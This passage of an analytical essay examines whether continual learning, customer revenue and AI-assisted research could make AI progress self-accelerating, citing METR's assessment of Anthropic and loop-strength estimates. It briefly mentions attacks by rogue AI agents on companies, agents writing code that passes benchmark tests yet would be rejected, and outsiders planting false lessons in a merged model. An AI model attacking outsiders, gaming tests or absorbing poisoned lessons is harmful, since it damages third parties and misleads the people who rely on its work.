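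The paper's remedy is to have the copies learn from each other's predictions. This works even when the predictions come from slightly outdated versions, because late in training most updates change only a few of a model's answers. But it means that the copies pool what they learn by teaching one another, which Hinton says is slower than sharing parameters. According to Patel, the researcher Beren Millidge has suggested something similar on a large scale, in which specialised agents would do jobs and then bring what they learned back to a "hive mind" model that distils it in batches. Such a model could learn at machine speed, so the process might still be much quicker than a human education.

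Averaging also nearly erases lessons from rare cases. If only one copy in a million has encountered the accounting fraud, and its update would strengthen a connection by 0.1, the average change is 0.0000001. The developer would have to find the important experiences first and give them extra weight, which requires some way to tell a valuable exception from a fluke.

The merged model must also keep its older skills. A neural network uses the same parameters for many abilities, so training on new work can damage older abilities, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Developers can limit it by mixing old examples into the new training, which takes more computing. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, Sutton calls the problem "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm from his group. The published algorithm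 periodically resets a few little-used units so that a network can keep learning. Keeping a network able to learn is a related problem, and solving it does not by itself show that a model serving millions of clients would forget nothing.

Sutton and his colleague Javed also believe that the world is so much more complex than any agent that the agent's picture of it is always approximate and needs constant updating. They call this the big world hypothesis. It is a good argument for learning on the job, but it counts against the idea that one model could learn every job, because a model much smaller than the world has to leave most of it out.

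### Outcomes that arrive late or not at all

Silver and Sutton want agents to learn from "grounded rewards", which are signals that come from the consequences of an agent's actions. If an expert judges a plan before anyone tries it, the agent can't discover a better plan that the expert undervalues. A language tutor could instead learn from its pupils' exam results, and a health assistant from its users' sleep and resting heart rate.

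Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more while working with a program that checks proofs. This is strong evidence that a system can learn a great deal from its own attempts. It doesn't show whether a system can learn as much from being deployed, because AlphaProof learned without customers and software could check its proofs exactly.

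Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier systems mastered games and simulations but not open-ended problems with many unclear rewards. They argue that the world is full of measurable signals that could serve as rewards, and that users can help the system choose and combine them. A small amount of human feedback would then steer a large amount of independent learning.

Some of their examples show how hard this would be. They suggest that a scientific agent working on global warming might learn from measurements of carbon dioxide. But the level in the atmosphere responds slowly to millions of causes, so the agent could learn almost nothing from it about whether a particular suggestion was good. Their list of possible signals also includes "likes", but Meta's experiment with hearts showed how misleading these can be. Profit and sales are better grounded, but they also depend on many things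 besides the agent's actions.

Long tasks make the shortage worse. Patel points out that an agent may have to work at a computer for two hours before anyone can tell whether it succeeded. A million copies doing two-hour tasks would produce 4 million results in an eight-hour day. If each copy worked on six-month projects, they would produce only 2 million results in a year, and no single result would show which of the project's thousands of decisions had determined the outcome.

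Yu and colleagues avoided these difficulties by having their computer-using agent practise on automatically checked tasks and letting it go back to just before a mistake. Their system can run more than 2,000 virtual computers at once, across over 100 environments. The experiment is one of the best recent demonstrations that experience from many parallel machines can improve a single model. However, the resulting 27-billion-parameter model scored only 36.9 on OSWorld 2.0, less than half its score on OSWorld Verified. An agent at work in a real company has no automatic check on its tasks, and it can't return to an earlier point to see whether a different email to a client would have saved a contract.

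Real jobs would still add to such practice, because customers and colleagues supply information that the model lacks. The best arrangement may be for an agent to find out on the job what it can't do, then practise it on machines that can be reset.

### Secrets and shared mistakes

What an agent learns on a job comes from the client's files. A law firm may want an agent to get better at its own cases but object strongly if the improvement reaches the opposing firm. Removing names isn't always enough, because an agent that has learned how a particular manufacturer reduces its costs may have learned a trade secret. Once that lesson is part of the model's parameters, the developer can't delete it as it could a written note.

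Pooling is easier inside one organisation. Patel imagines a new AI worker that reads a company's messages and documents in minutes and takes on the skills of the AI employees already there. A company with 1,000 such workers would gain four person-years of experience a day without sharing any of it with a competitor. This could be commercially valuable long before clients agreed to pool what their AI workers learn with other companies, but it would produce thousands of separately trained models, none of which knew every job.

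Wider sharing also spreads errors. An accountant who misunderstands a new tax rule harms a few clients, but if a merged model gets the rule wrong, a million copies could make the same mistake the next morning. Averaging cancels errors that differ from copy to copy but leaves the ones they share. Because the copies act on a shared error, it shapes the experience they collect next, much as the simulated police in the earlier example kept finding crime where the program had sent them. An outsider who learned how the model selects its lessons could also plant a false one.

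The usual tests and trial releases would catch some of these mistakes, but they take time. A company that checked each merge for a month could still pool a great deal, but its copies would learn in monthly steps rather than overnight. Errors that take longer than that to appear would get through.

### How soon, and who would benefit

The people who make this argument don't think it describes current AI. Sutskever expects a system that learns as well as a person in about five to 20 years, and believes the key to reliable generalisation is still missing. He later clarified that larger models of the present kind will keep improving but still lack "something important" (The Decoder, 2025). In June 2025 Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn on the job as easily as a person in any white-collar work. The commenter from *AI 2027* put the same milestone at the end of 2028, mainly because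 he expects AI to speed up AI research first.

Patel sees AI companies' spending as a sign that models able to learn on the job are still some way off. The companies pay heavily for environments that teach models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel, which would be a poor investment if models were about to pick up such skills themselves. The companies could reply that it is cheaper to teach a common tool once than to have every copy learn it. A reader of the Dwarkesh Podcast suggests that practice in enough different environments may also teach a model how to learn. If so, models trained in more environments should pick up unfamiliar tasks faster, with no further training, which can be tested.

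Patel expects continual learning to arrive in stages, with a crude version first and human-level ability perhaps five to ten years after December 2025. He thinks rivals would see roughly how the first version worked, copy it and improve it a little. He therefore doubts that the first company to make progress would dominate the market through ever wider deployment.

Sutskever gives a different reason, which is that he expects companies to specialise. One might be far ahead in litigation and another in some other complicated business, because each will have put so much computing and experience into its own field that others won't want to start from nothing. Patel objected that a system able to learn anything shouldn't have to specialise. They disagree about how easily experience can move between models. If merging models is easy, a company could combine the litigation model with all the others,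 and the specialised niches would disappear. The harder merging is, the longer those niches would last and the longer a single model that has learned every job would take to appear.

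## Use that pays for computing power

AI developers can collect customers' money much more easily than they can learn from customers' work. A law firm that refuses to share its files still pays for its AI, and the developer can spend that money on chips like any other revenue. The strength of the revenue loop depends on how much more people use a better model, what they pay for it, how much of the money is spent on computing power, and how much that power improves the next model.

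### More capable models and more use

Figures that OpenAI gave investors suggest that ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users in autumn 2026, more than twice as many as in April 2025. About 100 million people, or 8.5% of weekly users, pay for it, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). The rest use it without a subscription, although OpenAI has begun to show advertisements.

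Business adoption is growing more slowly. In the US Census Bureau's survey, the share of firms using AI rose from about 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026. The share is much higher among firms whose spending on AI tools Ramp tracks through cards and invoices, but Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) reports that it rose by only 0.4 percentage points in August, to 56.1%.

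A firm that has adopted AI may still get little from it. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of over 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. Fortune reports that large firms have struggled to fit AI into complicated organisations, and suggests that attacks by rogue AI agents on outside companies may have damaged trust. A better model doesn't remove these obstacles by itself. For example, a bank that takes six months to approve a new tool will take that long however good the tool is.

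The best evidence that capability attracts use comes from programming. You and Bye (2026) suggest in *An update on AI’s most important number* that coding agents reached a critical threshold around the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Anthropic's revenue then more than tripled in three months. Much of its growth comes from existing customers. A group of customers who spent $100 on Claude a year earlier would now be spending about $900, according to *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026). Some of that increase probably reflects more employees getting access, and would have happened even if the model had stayed the same.

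Customers also notice which model is better at the moment. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) links Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 partly to users' dislike of several Claude models and the strength of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The risk of losing customers gives each company a strong reason to improve its models. But when a customer moves from Claude to ChatGPT, the industry as a whole doesn't gain any money to spend on chips.

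### What customers pay

The revenue figures vary in reliability. OpenAI's annual figures come from unpublished audited accounts. Tolomia (2026), in *OpenAI's leaked financials reveal soaring losses as it prepares to go public*, reports that the blogger Ed Zitron obtained the accounts and the Financial Times verified them. The source for OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 is an unnamed person quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Anthropic's figures come from the prospectus it filed with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public in November 2026.

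| Company and period | Revenue | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $3.7 billion | Audited, leaked |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | Audited, leaked |
| OpenAI, July to September 2026 | $10 billion | Unnamed source |
| OpenAI, end of November 2026 | About $50 billion a year | Press report |
| Anthropic, January to June 2026 | $16.3 billion | Company filing |
| Anthropic, July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | Company filing |
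| Anthropic, end of October 2026 | $81 billion a year | Company filing |

The yearly figures for late 2026 are run rates, which extrapolate recent revenue to a full year. They show rapid changes sooner than annual accounts do, but a good month can push them above the year's actual revenue.

When a customer buys through a cloud provider, OpenAI's revenue figures include only the share it receives, while Anthropic's include the full price. Cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). The difference is probably too small to change the general picture, because Anthropic's entire spending on sales, marketing and partners, which includes the cloud companies' fees, was $3.2 billion in that period, or about a fifth of its revenue.

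According to You and Bye, the two companies' combined run rate rose from $2.1 billion at the start of 2024 to $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and about $105 billion by August. Growth was faster in each period than in the one before, and You and Bye describe it as at least as fast as that of any company of similar size in history.

Revenue growth has since slowed. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, after more than 140% in the second. OpenAI's run rate did not change in October and November, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). The companies' figures for the end of October add up to about $131 billion, a rise of a quarter in roughly three months. If that pace continued, revenue would grow about 2.4-fold in a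 year, compared with 4.7-fold in 2025.

One slow quarter isn't enough to tell whether the boom is ending. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic's growth to pick up again and mentions claims that AI use dips in the summer. More usefully, You and Bye separate revenue due to progress from revenue due to diffusion, the gradual spread of a technology to people who could already have used it. They think revenue would almost certainly keep growing for a while if models stopped improving tomorrow. So even when revenue and capability rise together, better capability may not have caused all of the revenue growth.

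Competition also keeps developers from collecting much of the value they create. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI regained momentum partly through aggressive price cuts. In a Capgemini study cited in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026), 59% of executives at large companies planned to use more open-weight models because AI costs were exceeding their budgets. Research cited by Cunningham and colleagues estimates that chatbots are worth much more to consumers than companies earn from them. Users benefit from that difference, but developers can't spend it on chips.

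### Who pays for the chips

In 2025, OpenAI's revenue covered 38% of its $34 billion in costs. Research and development alone cost $19.2 billion, about one and a half times its revenue. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an operating loss of $10.9 billion, so revenue covered about 48% of its costs. Investors and lenders had to fund the rest.

Anthropic comes much closer to covering its costs, with revenue equal to about 97% of its operating costs in the third quarter of 2026. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company earned about 70 cents for each dollar it spent on computing in late 2025, and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. The ratio fell in the third quarter as computing costs rose.

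Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had raised $141 billion in total and still had $131 billion, so its record so far makes it a good example of a company financed by its customers. But by November it had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). That is 11 years of revenue at October's rate. About $70 billion falls due within 12 months, nearly four times Anthropic's annualized spending on computing in the first half of 2026.

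The company is preparing for customers it doesn't yet have. Its share sale, including a private sale to a group of chip and cloud companies, raised $107 billion, more than three times what customers had paid it in the first nine months of the year. Cunningham and colleagues describe the budgets of AI laboratories in general as largely financed by investors' expectations.

Most of the construction doesn't appear in the developers' accounts. Anthropic's capital spending was only $482 million in the first half of 2026 because it rents most of its computing from companies that build the data centres. Some of those companies also own part of Anthropic. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic, which has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon through 2036. Google has invested about $23 billion, and Anthropic has committed to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google in return.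 Critics call such deals circular, because a supplier's investment can return as sales and make demand look stronger than it is.

Lenders also supply part of the money. Hindustan Times describes arrangements in which a specially created company borrows to buy chips and rents them to Anthropic, while the chipmaker Broadcom guarantees the debt. The first arrangement raised $35 billion, and in October Broadcom announced another worth $63 billion.

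A developer can use investors' money to buy chips now, based on revenue it expects in 2029. Current trends are therefore poor evidence about the feedback loop between use and computing power, because investors might have financed many of the same data centres on good benchmark results even if there had been few customers.

### What more computing buys

Developers have learned a lot about how capability rises with training compute, because they have trained models at many scales. Cunningham and colleagues draw on Epoch AI's research to estimate that multiplying training compute by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points to a model's ECI score. The odd number 2.7 comes from natural logarithms. If T is the factor by which compute rises, the gain in points is

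6.5 × ln T

Doubling compute therefore adds 4.5 points, tripling it adds 7 and multiplying it by ten adds 15. Each further 15 points needs another tenfold increase, so a developer must keep multiplying its computing power to make steady progress.

Epoch AI finds that the best models' ECI scores have risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Tripling training compute every year would account for half of that, and the other 7 points would have to come mainly from better algorithms and data. Algorithmic progress would supply those 7 points if efficiency also tripled every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, and counted for as much as compute. The match between this sum and the observed rise is only weak evidence, because published estimates of algorithmic progress range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year and reliable figures for training compute since 2024 are scarce.

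The rule also may not hold when training methods change. *METR Time Horizons* (2026), an essay on the time-horizon measurements, argues that the pace of progress roughly doubled during 2024 and 2025 while computing costs grew no faster than before. Developers had found that reinforcement learning could greatly improve models while using a small part of the total training compute. The essay expects progress to slow once reinforcement learning uses a large share of that compute, because developers can't keep multiplying it cheaply. If this is right, an estimate based on older models understates what well-used compute can do during a period of fast progress and overstates how long the period will last.

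### How strong the loop is

Two published numbers allow a rough estimate of the loop's strength, although neither source makes the calculation. One is the estimate that ten times as much training compute adds 15 ECI points. The other is the finding in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a forecast by the AI Futures Project, that the leading AI company's annualised revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 ECI points.

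Together, these figures form a feedback loop. Ten times the compute produces a model 15 points better on the ECI, which brings in ten times the revenue, which pays for ten times the compute again. In terms of elasticities, the response of revenue to capability is ln 10/15, or about 0.15, and multiplying it by the response of capability to compute, 6.5, gives about one. The ECI's arbitrary unit cancels out in the multiplication.

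A strength of one would put the revenue loop at the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, even if algorithms did not improve.

The result depends heavily on the choice of revenue figures. Using the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic removes the effect of one company overtaking the other. The table also relies on the assumption that ECI rose by 14 points a year throughout.

| Revenue used | ECI points for each tenfold rise | Strength of the loop |
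|---|---|---|
| Leading company, AI Futures Project's estimate | 15 | 1.0 |
| Both companies, January 2025 to August 2026 | 19 | 0.8 |
| Both companies, August to October 2026 | 36 | 0.4 |

The last row covers only three months, and one popular product could change it. It still shows how quickly the estimate falls when revenue growth slows but models keep improving at the same rate.

All three rows are probably too high because they attribute the whole rise in revenue to capability. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing a company devotes to serving customers. Diffusion and marketing contribute too. OpenAI spent $5.7 billion on sales and marketing in 2025. If new capability caused only half the growth in revenue, the strengths would fall to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. Nobody has measured capability's actual share. A useful test would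 be to compare the growth in spending among customers who kept the same model with the growth among those who got a better one.

Like the general condition for acceleration, the calculation assumes that computing power grows in proportion to revenue. This can hold if developers spend a constant share of their revenue on training. Even a company that always spends a tenth can buy ten times as much training when its revenue rises tenfold. The assumption fails if the share falls, which could happen if customers' agents need so much computing power that less is left for training, or if a company starts paying dividends.

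The loop would also fail if customers' money replaced investors' money instead of adding to it. Suppose OpenAI's quarterly revenue rose from $10 billion to $20 billion, while investors who had been contributing $10 billion a quarter stopped. Its budget would stay about the same, so it could buy no more computing power than before. For now, rising revenue may be encouraging investors to contribute more, so that each dollar from customers brings in several dollars of capital. This strengthens the loop while investors remain confident, but a disappointing year could reduce spending by more than the lost sales, because investors might also contribute less.

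Companies may also hold off spending money on training for non-financial reasons. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express.

Finally, the calculation treats the price of computing power as fixed. One company can buy more chips without much effect on their price, but the whole industry can't. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the cost of renting computing power rose by 30% over four months in early 2026, after historically falling by about 30% a year. A developer whose budget grew by 30% over those months could rent no more computing power than before.

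A strength between 0.2 and 0.8 therefore seems more plausible than a strength of 1, although the evidence is too thin to rule out values outside that range. At 0.4, the revenue loop could not produce acceleration on its own, but the other loops would need to add only 0.6 to reach 1.

### Limits on money and chips

Spending can't grow much faster than the economy for very long. If AI revenue kept tripling every year, You and Bye calculate, it would reach the size of today's world economy in about six years. They don't offer this as a forecast, but it implies that within six years either the growth will slow or AI will have transformed the economy.

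Investors can spend ahead of revenue, but they run into the same limit. *METR Time Horizons* argues that after 2030, further scaling at the recent pace would cost trillions of dollars, so growth in computing would have to slow considerably. Cheaper chips would lessen the slowdown. If training budgets grew by only 20% a year while the price of computing resumed its 30% annual fall, training compute would grow about 1.7-fold a year and add 3.5 ECI points, half as many as a yearly tripling would. Developers would then depend much more on better algorithms for progress.

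Physical shortages could slow the growth of computing power sooner. AI chips need large amounts of fast memory, and few companies make it. S&P Global (2026) reports that between March and August 2026, analysts raised their forecasts of the memory maker Micron's 2027 financial-year revenue from DRAM, the main kind of working memory, by 50%. They raised their profit forecasts by more because prices were rising. Higher prices encourage manufacturers to build more factories, which eventually relieves the shortage, but until then part of the spending meant for extra computing goes to higher prices for the same memory.

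Cunningham and colleagues name electricity as another possible constraint. A data centre needs either a grid connection or its own power plant, and a site where local opposition doesn't block it. Offering more money may not get a developer any of these sooner. Such delays could matter a great deal to the loop, because chips waiting in a warehouse can't be used for training, and they lose value as better ones come out.

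Financing might fall short before the power supply does. Anthropic warned investors that its suppliers rely on outside financing, and that if this becomes unavailable, promised capacity "may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered". Arizona Daily Star's *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) describes a worldwide fall in AI shares in October 2026, as borrowing costs rose and investors doubted that debt-funded data centres would pay off quickly.

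Anthropic can't easily cut its spending on computing if demand disappoints, because about 70% of the $630 billion in contracts that Tully examined can't be cancelled. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said in a podcast early in 2026 that a company that bought computing for tenfold annual growth and got only fivefold growth could go bankrupt. Anthropic's third-quarter growth works out at about 4.7-fold a year. Its cash gives it time to adjust, and it may not have planned for tenfold growth, but its margin for error shrinks as more of the contracts fall due.

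Fixed contracts also weaken the link between use and computing power for a few years. Anthropic has agreed to pay for some chips that it expects to arrive between 2028 and 2031. They will arrive whether or not customers use Claude more in 2027, provided everyone involved can still pay. A fall in use would slow the loop only when it was time to sign the next contracts.

Many investors bought the shares despite these objections. Anthropic's shares closed their first day 17% above the offer price, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut* (2026), even though analysts at Goldman Sachs don't expect a full year of positive free cash flow until 2030. Peter Singlehurst of the investment firm Baillie Gifford, which had invested about $1.5 billion before the listing, told reporters that most of the value will go to the companies with the best models, and that Anthropic is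 arguably the most likely to remain one of them. That is a reason to prefer Anthropic to its rivals, but it doesn't show that customers will pay for all the data centres the industry is building.

A better argument for the spending is the gap between what AI can do and what people use it for. If each new level of capability opens another market, as coding agents did, the slowdown after one boom is weak evidence about the next. You and Bye leave open how many such levels remain. An agent that could reliably handle a company's accounts or legal work would reach customers who have little use for a programming tool, and their payments could pay for a good deal more computing.

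If AI made the economy grow faster, the limit set by the economy would also rise, because chips could take the same share of a much larger economy. Investors who expect this are betting partly on what AI will do inside the laboratories that build it. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI, and says the company tells investors it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

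## AI used inside laboratories to build better AI

The research loop depends on a laboratory's own use of AI, so it can run without new customers. As soon as a new model is trained, engineers can use it to help build the next one, long before the public gets access.

Doubling the number of ChatGPT users would bring OpenAI money and some data, but it would not in itself make the company's researchers work faster. It could slow them down for a while, because chips being used to serve customers can't also run experiments.

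Customers and investors have nevertheless paid for a lot of equipment that a laboratory could use for research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate how large an AI workforce this equipment could support in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Their co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and a model produces about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a researcher a day. That is the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with an uncertainty range of 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes AI that matches expert researchers and costs no more to run than today's models. No laboratory has such AI yet, but one that developed it could run it on chips it already has.

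### An outside look at Anthropic

The best outside evidence on how well the research loop works is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff had access to Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. According to Mowshowitz, who quotes the assessment at length, the data included test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, code output, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

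The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also thinks Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but is less certain and wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

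The result depends partly on unreleased models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October 2026. Anthropic's technical report on an earlier release, Haiku 5.5, put the acceleration at 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes METR's higher figure to the unreleased models. Mowshowitz says that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, when Anthropic introduced Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. He was always sceptical of that reading and thinks the unreleased models rule it out.

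METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's training compute may have kept growing quickly, but its growth did not speed up. METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, Infobae reports, but stresses that this number is very uncertain. If the pace has doubled, then by that estimate Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

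Even when training compute is ruled out as the cause of a speed-up, the cause may be good hires, more chips for experiments or a lucky run of ideas rather than AI. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them and has made few fully autonomous contributions so far. METR saw signs that these contributions will soon matter more. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says that AI is speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

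Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove anything confidential, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check, but defends them because the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks". Researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit the evidence together even when they had all of it.

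METR has some independence from AI companies. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that it is funded by donations and takes no payment from these companies, though they give it free use of their models. Anthropic invited the study while preparing to sell shares, and some investors would welcome news that its AI was speeding up its research. But METR also said that the company's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said that they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

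The finding also surprised people well placed to predict it. METR explains that a marked acceleration had seemed unlikely because of diminishing returns and dependence on computing power. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Wishful thinking is therefore an unlikely explanation for the result, but the estimate still needs confirmation because it is surprising and outsiders can't check it.

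Salvaggio's objection that benchmarks miss whatever doesn't fit on a test applies strongly here. METR acknowledges that its index concentrates on tasks with checkable answers and may therefore exaggerate the gains. In another METR study, reported in its *Notes*, recent AI agents wrote code that passed a popular benchmark's tests, but the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of it.

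The best reply is that METR claims a doubling only for well-specified tasks. Even that narrow acceleration could feed the research loop, since much of AI research consists of improving a metric. METR also has evidence that the index has sometimes understated real-world effects. The baseline is a more serious worry, because if Anthropic progressed unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025, as METR thinks it may have, a return to a normal pace would look like an acceleration.

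### The laboratories' own figures

The companies publish several measures of how much AI contributes to their research. Most of the measures below come from collections by Chan and colleagues and by Cunningham and colleagues. The last two staff estimates come from press accounts of METR's assessment.

| Measure | Reported change | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of Anthropic's approved code | Low single digits in January 2025, over 80% in May 2026 | Counts routine code and a crucial idea alike |
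| Code that Anthropic's contributors merge per day | Eight times the 2021–2024 level by spring 2026 | AI may write longer code for the same job |
| Anthropic's research work that AI completes under only high-level supervision | 1% in March 2026, 26% in August | Measures work done, which may be the easiest work |
| How often Claude beats human researchers at research decisions | 50% for 2025 models, 64% in April 2026 | Judges decisions, not the results of whole projects |
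| Anthropic staff's estimates of their own productivity gain | About 4 times with Mythos Preview, 6 with Mythos 5, 12 in October 2026 | People estimate such things badly |
| Share of OpenAI's research compute that runs internal coding models | Grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026 | Measures spending, and began at 1% or less |

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, acknowledges that eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much research. But he finds that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models all imply that coding agents have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. For example, if coding accounts for a third of a researcher's output, an eightfold rise in code multiplies the total by 8^(1/3), which is 2. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with him, and the assumption about conciseness is doubtful because a model can produce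 a thousand unnecessary lines in a minute.

The 26% figure is compatible with what METR heard about autonomous work, because AI might complete a quarter of a laboratory's tasks while people still make nearly all the most important advances. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). A doubling of research speed would therefore have to come largely from AI helping people with the work they still lead.

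Staff estimates are the weakest evidence. METR (2026) surveyed technical workers, who put their gains at 1.4 to 2 times, well below what Anthropic's employees report. METR warned that people struggle to answer complicated questions about numbers. METR (2026) had also reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, and concluded that its staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size, how it framed its questions and the limited detail they asked for. The October figure of 12 came from informal polls on the office messaging service Slack. People answered with little effort, and METR treats these polls as very weak evidence.

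Even if the poll answers are honest and accurate, they describe individuals, while the feedback loop depends on the speed of the whole laboratory. An engineer who writes code 12 times as fast may spend the time saved waiting for chips, reviewing other people's AI-written code or trying ideas that weren't worth trying by hand. If both figures are roughly right, the gap between the twelvefold gain in the polls and the doubled pace in the index suggests that much of the individual gain doesn't speed up the laboratory.

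OpenAI's measure shows that its researchers want much more help from AI than they did at the start of the year, and they presumably have some reason to use scarce computing power for it. The measure doesn't show what that help achieved. OpenAI has also said that people use AI assistance in practically every part of the company, but this is even less informative because asking a chatbot to tidy up an email counts as use.

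Tests of the models give mixed results. Cunningham and colleagues report that models generally outperform people given eight to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, such as making a piece of code run faster, but often fail at complex debugging. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. An automated system has come up with ideas, run experiments and written a paper that passed peer review for a conference workshop, where standards can be lower than in the main programme.

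Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude from tests of public models that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. The available tests become less reliable as AI gets better at research, which makes the feedback loop harder to track.

### How strong the research loop is now

None of these measures says whether the loop sustains itself. Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate using the condition for acceleration described earlier, which they rearrange into three factors:

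loop strength = r × u × c

The return to research effort, r, is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%. One estimate of r compares the growth rates of the two. Efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so has research effort, measured by the researchers and chips devoted to improving efficiency, which gives an r of about 1.

The parameter c is the number of ECI points a model gains when efficiency rises 2.7-fold. It is set at 6.5, the same as for an equal rise in training compute, assuming that better algorithms and more compute are interchangeable.

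The remaining factor, u, is the rise in research effort for each extra ECI point. Since the other two factors multiply to 6.5, the loop reaches a strength of one when u is 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so the loop would reach that strength if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

To estimate u, Cunningham and colleagues start from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its first coding agent. There was no conclusive evidence then that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain. Spread over 16 points, that gain puts u at about 9% a point. The strength of the loop is then 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or just under 0.6.

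Even this figure is probably too high. The authors think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. That gain is also for Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for Opus 4.8, so if Mythos Preview is the more capable model, the gain per point is smaller. Research effort also includes chips, not just engineers' productivity.

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing models. They also show that if a company spends its money efficiently, an input's share of the cost equals its elasticity. On those assumptions, making every researcher four times as productive multiplies research effort by only 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. The table applies this correction to their calculation.

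| Gain in researchers' productivity over 16 ECI points | Loop strength if research effort rises equally | Loop strength if researchers are a third of research effort |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 4 times | 0.56 | 0.19 |

On the figures in the right-hand column, the loop would have to become five to 11 times stronger to sustain itself. A sceptic can therefore accept the engineers' fourfold estimate and still conclude that an intelligence explosion is a long way off.

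The 9% figure is an average over a period that began with almost no benefit from AI, while the loop's present strength depends on what the latest improvement adds. Cunningham and colleagues think u has been rising. Anthropic's staff reported twice as large a gain from the October model as they had from Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If research effort actually doubled, the threshold would be met as long as the newer model was no more than 4.5 points better. If researchers account for only a third of the effort, the limit falls to 1.5 points. The polls are too unreliable to establish whether the threshold has been met, but they show how a loop that looks weak on average could be much stronger now.

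### What full automation could change

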